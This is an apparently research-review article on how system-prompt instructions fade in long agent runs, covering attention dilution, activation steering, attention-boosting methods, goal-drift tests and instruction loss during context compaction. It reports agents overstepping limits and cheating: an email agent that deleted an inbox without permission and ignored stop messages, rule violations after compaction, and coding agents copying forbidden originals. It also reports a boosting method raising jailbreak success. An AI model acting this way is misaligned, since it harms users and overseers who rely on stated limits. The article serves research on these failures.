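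Zhao and colleagues also limited the steering strength. From a set of candidate values, the system picks the largest one that keeps the steered next-token probabilities close to the unsteered ones:

α* = max { α : D(P ‖ P_α) ≤ ε }

Here P is the unsteered distribution, P_α is the steered one, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) and ε is the largest divergence allowed. Unlike a strength carried over from chat, this limit depends on how the model responds to the agent's own prompt.

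The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks each agent completed. The written workflows are step-by-step instructions drawn from past runs and placed in the context.

| Model | No memory | One vector for all tasks | Vector for each task | Written workflows | Vector and workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 24% | 24% | 31% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 27% | 40% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 47% | 57% | 63% | 66% |

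The task-specific vector helped all three models, but its gains on the other benchmarks varied. In online shopping, MiniCPM3-4B's average score rose from 32.2 to 43.5, while Qwen3-8B's rose only from 46.3 to 48.2. In the science tasks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 25.0 to 26.1 and Qwen3-4B's did not improve.

Using one vector for a whole benchmark could lower scores sharply. With a difference-of-means vector like those Panickssery and colleagues introduced, Qwen3-8B's shopping score fell from 46.3 to 20.7 and its science score from 25.0 to 9.2. An analysis of the vectors suggests one reason. As the team pooled more past tasks, the parts of the vector linked to specific skills, such as placing an object, first grew and then shrank, while the parts linked to general habits, such as exploring, kept growing.

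Agents completed more tasks with a vector added at every token for up to 50 turns than without one, which is encouraging for long runs. But the success rate covers the whole run, so it does not show whether the vector was still useful at step 40. The vector may have helped mostly early on, by giving the agent a better plan.

Successful runs also end sooner, which makes it harder to study what steering does late in a run. In the one task for which the paper gives step counts, heating an object and putting it away, the unsteered agent took 33 steps and the steered agent took 14. If that is typical, the steered runs that lasted longest were mostly the ones where steering had not worked. Copying runs partway through and continuing them with and without the vector, as described earlier, would give a fairer comparison.

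Zhao and colleagues list the constant vector as one of their method's weaknesses, because a task needs different skills at different stages. Steering towards searching is useful until the agent has found the object, but may get in the way after that. A safety vector would have this problem only if the desired behaviour changed during the run, and a rule such as asking before deleting files stays the same throughout.

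The paper also compares an agent that had only a written workflow with one that had only a steering vector. Both had to put two CDs in a safe and could carry only one at a time. When the simulation rejected the attempt to pick up the second CD, the agent with the written workflow acted as if it were holding that CD and repeatedly tried to put it in the safe. The steered agent delivered the first CD and went back for the second. This shows that an agent can fail at a task while correct instructions are still in its context, but it is a single example chosen by the team. Across all the ALFWorld tasks, the written workflows did better than the vector in every model.

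## How a system prompt's influence fades as the context grows

A rule in a system prompt can have less effect at token 50,000 than at token 500, even though it is still in the context. The prompt influences the model's output directly, through attention, and indirectly, through earlier text that the model wrote under the prompt's influence.

### Attention dilution

If a model spread its attention evenly over all the tokens in its context, a prompt of P tokens would receive this share after t further tokens:

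share = P / (P + t)

If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 500-token system prompt would receive half of it after 500 further tokens, 5% after 9,500 and 0.5% after 99,500. This decline is called attention dilution. It can happen abruptly in an agent run, where a single 9,000-token log file would cut the prompt's share from 50% to 5%.

Real attention is far from even. A token's weight is proportional to e raised to a score for how well its key matches the current query. If every prompt token scored b points higher than every other token, the share would be

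share = P × eᵇ / (P × eᵇ + t)

To keep half of the attention after 99,500 more tokens, each token of the 500-token prompt would need 199 times the weight of each later token, which requires a gap b of about 5.3. Trained models produce larger gaps. In the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small research model, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) found a typical gap of 17 to 18 points between the highest and lowest scores that a token assigns.

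So a model could in principle keep attending to its instructions in a very long context. But uneven attention can also weaken the prompt's influence. Some layers attend more to recent tokens, and many trained models attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because it absorbs attention while carrying little information.

### The self-chat test

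*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea that dilution makes chatbots drift from their instructions. The researchers gave two copies of the same chatbot their own system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the latest message to it with a standard question and had it answer again. A short program scored the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test used 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

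In 200 eight-round conversations between a LLaMA2-chat-70B chatbot and another copy of the model with a different system prompt, the chatbot followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it could only have inferred from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its system prompt.

Li and colleagues then tracked how much attention one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B paid to the system prompt. The share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between its replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly across the context, the share would have declined smoothly regardless of who was writing. They explain the pattern using a simplified transformer, in which the model's own text stays close to the text it came from, while outside text adds unrelated material. If that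 is right, an agent's attention to its system prompt would fall more when it reads tool results than when it writes, though the experiment included no tools.

Attention and adherence falling together does not show that one caused the other, as the team acknowledges. They tested the connection with a remedy called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention π to a power k between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest to fit:

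π′ = πᵏ

With k = 0.5, a share of 5% becomes 22% and a share of 0.5% becomes 7%, so the boost is proportionally larger when the prompt has faded more. On LLaMA2-chat-70B, the team compared split-softmax with classifier-free guidance and with repeating the system prompt before user messages, setting the strengths so that each method lowered MMLU accuracy by about the same amount. Split-softmax gave equal or better adherence overall. Classifier-free guidance did very well in the first round but lost its advantage later. Split-softmax worked best early in the conversation, and repetition worked best late.

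The simplest way to counter dilution is to repeat the system prompt. A 500-token prompt inserted once every 10,000 tokens stays at about 5% of the context as the context grows, and a developer can do this without access to the model's internals. The drawback is that the repeated copies take up context space.

The success of split-softmax supports the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra attention to the instructions could also offset a loss of influence that has some other cause. The hypothesis is still the usual explanation. *DIAL* gives it as the reason instructions drift, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes it as a contributing mechanism. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that drift persists in recent models, which follow a single first-turn constraint less well as a conversation approaches 50 turns.

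### Two prompts and one continuation

Xiang measured the prompt's influence inside the model instead of inferring it from attention. The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it. The experiment takes two prompts, x and x′, and adds the same human-written passage c after each. The model processes both versions, and Xiang compares its residual stream h at the same token t of the passage:

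δ(t) = ‖h(x′ + c, t) − h(x + c, t)‖

The text after the prompts was identical, so any difference must come from the prompts. Some pairs of prompts differed in one word, and others were paraphrases, English and French versions of a sentence, or two unrelated sentences. Each kind had 100 pairs, with eight passages per pair. The models were Pythia, with up to 1 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with up to 1.5 billion.

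The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt:

δ(t) ∝ t^(−α)

Under even attention, the long-run decline would have an exponent α of 1. Beyond the first few layers, the trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, the difference becomes about 12 times smaller as the distance grows 64-fold, from 16 to 1,024 tokens (64^0.6 ≈ 12). At 1, it would become 64 times smaller. Untrained models of the same design had exponents of 0.2 to 0.5 in these layers, so training made the prompt's trace fade faster.

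These exponents describe the part of the difference that was the same whichever passage followed. In the deeper layers of trained models, the full difference shrank somewhat more slowly, because its direction increasingly depended on the passage.

Unrelated sentences started further apart than prompts that differed in one word, but the gap closed at nearly the same rate. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for one-word changes. If system prompts behave the same way, more emphatic wording might strengthen a rule's initial influence without making it last longer.

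Prompt length is likely to matter more. In the first layer of the untrained Pythia models, the decline closely followed P/(P + t), where t is the number of tokens after the prompt and the fitted P was near the prompt's actual length. Xiang's prompts had only about 30 tokens. By this formula, increasing t from 16 to 1,024 cuts the share of a 30-token prompt 23-fold, but that of a 500-token prompt only threefold. The influence of long system prompts should therefore start to fade later than that of the prompts in the experiment.

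The measured exponents may not hold over an agent run. The passages had at most about 2,000 tokens, and none of the models Xiang measured had been trained to follow instructions. In the trained Qwen models, the decline also slowed towards the end of the passages. In the first layer of the smaller model, this slowing seems to come from attention that rises and falls with distance from the prompt. Xiang ruled out three other explanations but does not know what determines the rhythm.

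### The theorem and its limits

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference at the final layer of a model with L layers:

δ(t) ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

C is a constant that depends on the model's weights. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that activations stay away from zero before normalisation. Under these assumptions, the prompt's trace in a long enough context must shrink at least as fast as 1/t, apart from the slowly growing logarithmic factor. Xiang shows that this bound cannot be improved for a simplified model with even attention.

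The limit is informative only when the context length t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where P is the prompt length and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In Pythia-160m, Δ is 17 to 18, so e^Δ is more than 10 million, and even with a 30-token prompt the context would have to be hundreds of millions of tokens long. The logarithmic factor is also large at ordinary context lengths, at about 10¹⁴ for a 12-layer model at 1,024 tokens.

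The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents of 0.55 to 0.7, and it gives no guarantee at step 200 of an agent run. It also does not cover models with recurrent layers, such as the Qwen 3.5 model that Yap steered, and its proof does not apply to models in which some layers attend only to recent tokens.

### Direct and relayed influence

A system prompt can influence a later token directly, when the token attends to the prompt itself, or by relay, when it attends to a token in between that has already absorbed information from the prompt. Relaying is possible even when two different prompts are followed by the same text, because the model's internal representations of that text differ.

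Relaying cannot happen in the first layer, because the tokens in between have not yet absorbed anything. In deeper layers of an untrained network, relaying accounted for 73–97% of the difference that remained at the end of the passage, and the relayed influence hardly declined with distance. In Pythia-160m, the relayed influence began to fade with distance early in training, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. Attention sinks appeared later, so they cannot have started this fading.

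In the fully trained model, the two paths are hard to separate. From the sixth layer on, the direct part decayed with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with about 0.2, but their sum decayed with an exponent of about 0.6. The sum can fall faster than either part because the parts increasingly point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

Attention weights can therefore be a misleading measure of a prompt's influence. They leave out information relayed through other tokens, and they include attention to sinks, which doesn't reflect the prompt's content even when the sinks lie inside it. A monitor could show steady attention to the system prompt while the rules in it were losing their effect. This also limits what we can conclude from the single attention head that Li and colleagues tracked.

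Xiang's stronger evidence for dilution comes from cancelling it. The intervention adds a bonus to the attention score of each prompt token, and the bonus grows with the context:

bonus = s × log((P + t) / P)

This exactly offsets dilution under even attention when s = 1. In an untrained Pythia-160m, it almost stopped the prompt's trace from fading. In the trained model, it lowered the exponents from 0.56–0.98 to 0.11–0.29. A version tuned separately for each attention head made the prompt's influence grow with distance, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by at least 140%.

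A network that far from its normal state may not work as usual, so Xiang ran a control that gave the same bonus to a stretch of text just after the prompt. At s = 1, boosting the prompt lowered the last-layer exponent from 0.65 to 0.25 and raised perplexity by 16%, while the control lowered the exponent only to 0.53 and raised perplexity by 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came from attention to the prompt, which is good evidence that dilution causes the fading in these small models.

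### The effect on the next token

A difference in hidden states matters only if it changes what the model writes. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing the prompt affects the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed text. Llama-3.1-8B first wrote 100-token poems on 1,089 topics, mostly in response to "Please write a poem about" followed by an animal. The researchers then put a different prompt in front of each finished poem and recomputed the probability of every token. The probabilities changed by an average of 1.0 percentage points when the new prompt was a reworded request to write the poem, and by 3.4 points when it was a request to rate the poem.

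The rating prompt's effect shrank as the poem went on, from about 4 points at token 10 to about 2 points at token 100 on the fitted curve. The same decline appeared in four other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, however, the effect seemed to level off above that of the reworded requests instead of converging with it. A hundred tokens is too few to tell whether the effect would eventually vanish. For Llama, the data are compatible with a long-run effect between zero and 1.7 points.

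*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) uses a similar measure that would suit agent transcripts. It scores the same response y under two contexts, C and C̃, that differ in one passage, such as an instruction, and adds up the differences:

Φ(y) = Σ [log p(yₜ | C, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | C̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

An experimenter could apply this to an agent by computing each term for a recorded run with and without the system prompt. Suppose the agent asked for permission before deleting a file at step 200. A large positive difference at that step would mean the prompt was still making the request more likely, while a difference near zero would mean the agent was just as likely to ask with the transcript alone.

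### Influence carried by the text

All of these measurements hold the later text fixed. In real use, the model writes much of that text itself, and the prompt affects what it writes. A system prompt can therefore lose nearly all of its direct influence while the behaviour it started continues.

Language is the clearest example. Xiang let Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m write freely from pairs of prompts, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a short window of the output which prompt had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences in detail, wording or genre between the prompts, but when the prompts differed in language it was right 81% of the time for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, against 50% for guessing. With the text held fixed, however, the internal trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a one-word change. The prompt influences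 the language of the first words, and after that the model continues in the language it sees. The test was small, with three scenes, and the effect was not permanent, since 4 to 11 of Qwen's 32 texts in each scene switched language, mostly to Chinese.

The more often a rule applies, the more examples of it the transcript gives the model to follow. "Always reply in French" produces an example in every reply, while "Never delete a file without asking" produces none until the agent first has a reason to delete something. If that happens at step 200, the model has to get the rule from the prompt itself. Safety rules are often of this second kind, so the fading measured with fixed text may matter more for them than for rules about language or style.

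The transcript can also counteract the prompt. If the agent has already deleted a file without asking, its context at later steps includes an example of it doing so. Even frequent good examples are not always enough to maintain the prompt's influence. In the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, the prompted Qwen3-8B fell from 91% to 71% even though its earlier on-concept replies were still in the context.

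Xiang's theorem implies that two prompts followed by the same text eventually give almost the same probabilities for the next token. But it does not rule out that small differences at each token add up to a lasting influence.

### Raising attention to the instructions

If the prompt fades because it gets too little attention, a developer who runs the model can give it more. Xiang tested the growing bonus on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the system prompt "answer only in French". With s = 0.5 and texts of 2,048 tokens, the share written entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the 0.5B model. For the 1.5B model, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the bonus.

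The boost also made the 1.5B model discuss the instruction itself more often, raising the share of texts that did so in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test forced the model to keep writing to a fixed length, and much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended. In more natural eight-turn conversations, late replies echoed the instruction no more than usual. Without a boost, 78% of these conversations stayed in French, compared with 84% or 91% with a growing boost, depending on its strength. Constant boosts of the same average size gave 84% and 88%. Each condition had 32 conversations, so the difference between 78% and 91% is four conversations.

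A growing boost was therefore no better than a constant one, but eight turns may be too few to tell them apart. Under even attention, multiplying the weight of every prompt token by a constant M has the same effect on the share as making the prompt M times longer:

share = M × P / (M × P + t)

With M = 10, the 500-token prompt's share of attention falls to half after 5,000 tokens instead of 500, and to 5% after 95,000 instead of 9,500. A constant boost delays the decline but doesn't stop it. A difference between the two kinds of boost might appear only in runs much longer than Xiang's.

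Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, studied the constant boost in more detail. They describe a model's next step as a contest between rules from the instruction and rules from the rest of the context. Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at a given step. Adding a bonus B to the instruction's attention scores increases the strength that the competing rules need to override it by a factor of roughly

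(m × e^B + k) / (m + k)

When an instruction competes with one other rule of equal weight, multiplying the instruction's weight by ten cuts the competing rule's share of the total weight by a factor of 5.5. With 99 such competing rules, the same boost cuts their combined share by a factor of only 1.09. Only rules relevant to the current step count, so a long log file may do no harm. But if a run accumulates many passages that bear on the same decision, a constant boost gives less and less protection.

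The team tested their method on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B. Success at adopting a requested emotion rose from 69% with the instruction alone to 88% with the boost, with little loss of fluency or relevance. On jailbreaking tasks, success rose from 0% to 59%, so the method can also strengthen an instruction to misbehave.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) instead introduces SpotLight, a method that keeps the instructions' share of attention near or above a target. SpotLight measures the share at every token and, if the share is below the target, multiplies the weight of the instruction tokens by the target divided by the current share. The multiplier therefore grows as the share falls. With a target of 10% and a current share of 0.5%, the multiplier is 20, which brings the share to about 9%.

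In five-turn conversations, accuracy at following instructions fell by an average of 18.2% from the first turn to the last without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it, across models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Setting the target too high makes the output incoherent or irrelevant. When Guardieiro and colleagues set a target of 40% and asked a model instructed to sound sad how it defined art, it expressed sadness and never answered the question.

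### Boosting with a check

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, try to prevent this kind of damage by checking every boosted token. Their method multiplies the stored keys of the instruction tokens by 100, which changes how much attention those tokens get. At each step, it computes the next-token probabilities with and without the boost. It accepts the boosted model's top choice only if that token's probability without the boost is at least half that of the unboosted model's top choice. Otherwise, it halves the number of boosted layers and tries again. If no setting passes, it uses the unboosted prediction.

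The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems with a required answer format. The last column is the average over all the study's benchmarks.

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 79% | 83% | 70.0 |
| SpotLight, 30% target | 99% | 38% | 59.4 |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 95% | 79% | 72.1 |
| Boost with rejection | 99% | 87% | 76.5 |

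With the higher target, SpotLight got nearly every answer into the right format but cut the number of correct answers by more than half. The rejection method improved both scores, though it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 16%. Most of the tests were single requests.

Over a long run, the check could become a weakness because it relies on the unboosted model's predictions, which already reflect the faded prompt. Suppose that at step 200 the unboosted model gives a 70% probability to a token that starts a deletion and 20% to one that starts a request for permission. Boosting makes the request the more likely choice, but the check rejects it because 20% is less than half of 70%. The method can therefore make the model follow the instruction when the probabilities are close, but not when the prompt's influence has mostly faded.

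## Whether agents keep to their system prompt over long tasks

In tests of whole agent runs, most of the recent models kept to the goal in their system prompt for dozens of steps, even under pressure, but several lost it after taking over from an agent that had already gone wrong. This pattern is less regular than the gradual drift we would expect if the prompt's influence faded as the context grew. Instructions can also disappear altogether when software summarises the context.

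### The trading test

Much of the evidence on goal drift comes from a simulated investment fund in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent checks prices and trades stocks. Every stock serves one goal at the expense of the other.

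During the run, user messages push the agent towards the other goal. They include news of rival funds doing better, emails from unhappy investors and staff, and distracting technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, it also sees articles praising the change. None of the messages contains a direct instruction to change its goal.

The drift score compares a run under pressure with one without it:

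drift = φ(no pressure) − φ(pressure)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks matching its goal. If it invested 80% in them without pressure and 60% with pressure, drift is 0.2.

The team tested four models from 2024. When the system prompt stated the profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift.

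In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched goals almost perfectly even after 64 steps of pursuing profits, in runs that reached more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

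### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step t:

drift(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned(t) − misaligned(t)) / total(t)

The score is 0 if the whole budget is in stocks that match the goal, 1 if it is all in the other stocks, and 0.5 if the agent has invested nothing. The score covers a single moment, so an agent that has drifted can get back to 0 by selling the wrong stocks.

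With profit as the goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure, across 10 random seeds. The team then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. All the continuations started from the same transcript, so a different transcript might have changed the ranking.

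Some of the measured drift came from how the models understood their instructions. They inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, and GPT-5-mini drifted when the system prompt did not say that the budget included the stocks already held. It recovered when the prompt said so. A model that misunderstands how much to sell can get the same score as one that has adopted the wrong goal.

The same problem complicates the goal-switching test, in which agents minimised emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then had to switch to profits. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably afterwards. When the models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that should have switched 10 steps earlier, most drifted. In the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps. The others spent new money on profitable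 stocks but kept the old low-emission ones.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent ordered a hospital's emergency queue. The system prompt told it to put insured patients first. Patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed it to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order:

drift(t) = pairs in the wrong order / all pairs that could be in the wrong order

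Most of the newer models kept to the goal for 45 steps, and only Qwen3-235B still departed noticeably from it after taking over a run that had drifted. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A queue may also be easier to correct, since a new ordering can replace the old one, while unwanted stocks have to be sold. The team used only five seeds, and a model's own values could affect its willingness to rank patients by insurance.

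A simple test of obedience to the system prompt did not predict resistance to drift. The team put a user message with the opposite goal straight after the system prompt and tracked which goal the agent followed over 10 steps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, yet it resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several tests. A developer who checks only whether an agent puts the system prompt above a user's request could therefore choose one that drifts easily.

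The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, so current agents may recover better from a bad transcript.

### Following the prompt or following the record

When an agent keeps to its goal for 30 steps, it may be following the system prompt or repeating what it did before. To tell which, Menon and colleagues had a model maximise profits for 15 steps, then edited the original system prompt to ask for low emissions and let the same model continue for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet consistently kept maximising profits, so the record of earlier steps influenced them more than the current prompt did.

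This helps explain how an agent can behave steadily even if it attends less and less to its system prompt. The agent's own record can keep its behaviour consistent with the prompt, but a record of mistakes can keep it off course.

Arike and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. First, they replaced the temporary-goal phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all models drifted much less than after a real phase, so distance from the system prompt had little effect by itself. They then kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that the models were imitating the pattern in their context. But most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, and the team calls this evidence only suggestive. A repeated token is also an easier test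 of distance than a real run, where tool results contain material relevant to the agent's decisions.

If the explanation is right, agents should keep following rules for longer when compliance leaves a visible trace than when the rules only forbid something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared the two kinds of rule in a software debugging task of 5 to 25 turns, with contexts of up to about 35,000 tokens. The agent read eight formatting rules in a file on the second turn. At the end, it wrote an incident report, and a program checked whether the report followed the rules. The table shows compliance at turns 5 and 25 for three models, with 30 trials per figure.

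| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| End with a set audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

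Most of the decline in compliance that Gamage found comes from the rule against bullet points, and the models mostly kept following the other prohibitions. The data therefore support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that models follow prohibitions less over time but keep following requirements. A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, followed all the rules almost perfectly.

Gamage sees attention dilution as the main cause of the decline, but the agents' own earlier replies could also explain it. Once an agent has used bullet points in several replies, its context contains examples of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two causes and proposes repeating the late test with an earlier transcript that follows every rule.

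The study also suggests that length alone is not the main problem. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the prompt increased violations. The study tested two models with neutral descriptions of similar length, which accounted for 38% of the increase in one model and none of it in the other.

### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can remove an instruction all at once, without it fading gradually first. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting email without permission and ignored her messages telling it to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she ran to the computer to stop it and that it deleted her entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes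 an attempt to delete her emails.

In a post that Willison quotes on his blog, Yue says the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and thought she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop.

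Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act, and compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. They then told it in a new message to continue, without authorising any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

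Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was lost (37%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also misstate the task. In the paper's example, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

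*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models from different developers. Each model received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule, they took the prohibited action in 47% of cases. The rules therefore lowered the violation rate by 47 percentage points before compaction and 17 afterwards, a persistence of 0.36 (17/47).

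Compaction's impact depended heavily on where the rule appeared. A rule in a system message that the software preserved kept its full effect. When the rule came from a user message, a memory entry or a tool result, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 percentage points, respectively. Compaction therefore threatens instructions that arrive during the run more than it threatens a system prompt that the software resends in full. Violations also rose less for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing personal data (6 points), than for company-specific rules (50 points).

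Chen also checked that the violations came from losing the rule rather than from shortening the context. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long context that still contained it. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when Chen removed the rule from the summary, and never when Chen put the rule back. Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

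*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar comparison. No agent acted outside its authority when given the full context or a summary that kept the rules, but many did when the summary left out the rules.

Shortening an agent's context is safe only if the passage containing the rules stays in it. In Chen's tests, deleting the oldest messages led to more violations (38%) than summarising them (26%), while a method that kept the oldest message led to none. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that deleting old text may be safer than rewriting it, because agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as agents that used summaries. However, both methods in that comparison kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it.

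### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues measured the loss more broadly by inserting 15 kinds of instruction into long chats, tool-use records and research tasks. On average, 17% of the instructions survived one compaction. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the material and the summarising prompt. Instructions were more likely to survive in shorter contexts. In the tool-use records, the best summarisers kept about 90% of the instructions when the context had 10,000 tokens, while gpt-oss-120b, with the better of its two summarising prompts, kept about 36% at 100,000 tokens. Stressing that a rule was important helped only somewhat.

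None of the methods kept more than 29% of 126 rules that were already part of real coding tasks. These rules are a useful check because inserted instructions often have little to do with the surrounding text, which may make them unusually easy to lose.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied frontier models in much longer runs. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, and three rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. The rules appeared once, in the first user message. The prompt for each summary of the run so far asked for any constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93.

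| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

Some of the rise over a run may come from differences between models, since more of the later summaries come from models that compact more often. But a summary based on an earlier summary cannot recover a rule that the earlier one omitted, unless the rule appears somewhere else. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) makes the more general point that the software has to select what to keep without information about what the agent will need later, and every further compaction can only discard more.

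The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not cause it. They suggest that the cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

Task scores do not reveal such losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same no matter how early the software compacted their contexts, because they could reread their files to see what they had done, but those files did not contain the rules.

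The losses were smaller in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, where summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions. Summaries lost 6% of descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues think models keep the information they need to continue the task, and a model can continue without instructions about which files to leave alone. They did not measure how often the agents then violated the instructions missing from the summaries.

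### Reminders

Developers can repeat instructions during a run. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several ways to do this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day. Every four turns, judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. The score should have stayed steady, but it fell sharply as the models stopped playing the role.

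| Reminder | Score, first → last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role description, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role description, after detected drift | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction, after detected drift | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

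The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect. Sending reminders when the software detected drift worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule. One reason may be that the model had to drift before the software could respond. The software also detected drift so often that it usually sent more reminders than it would have on the schedule.

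For the tailored correction, another model was told which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote instructions to adjust them. This worked best, but it used ratings from the same questionnaire that measured success, so its advantage might be smaller on a different measure of the role.

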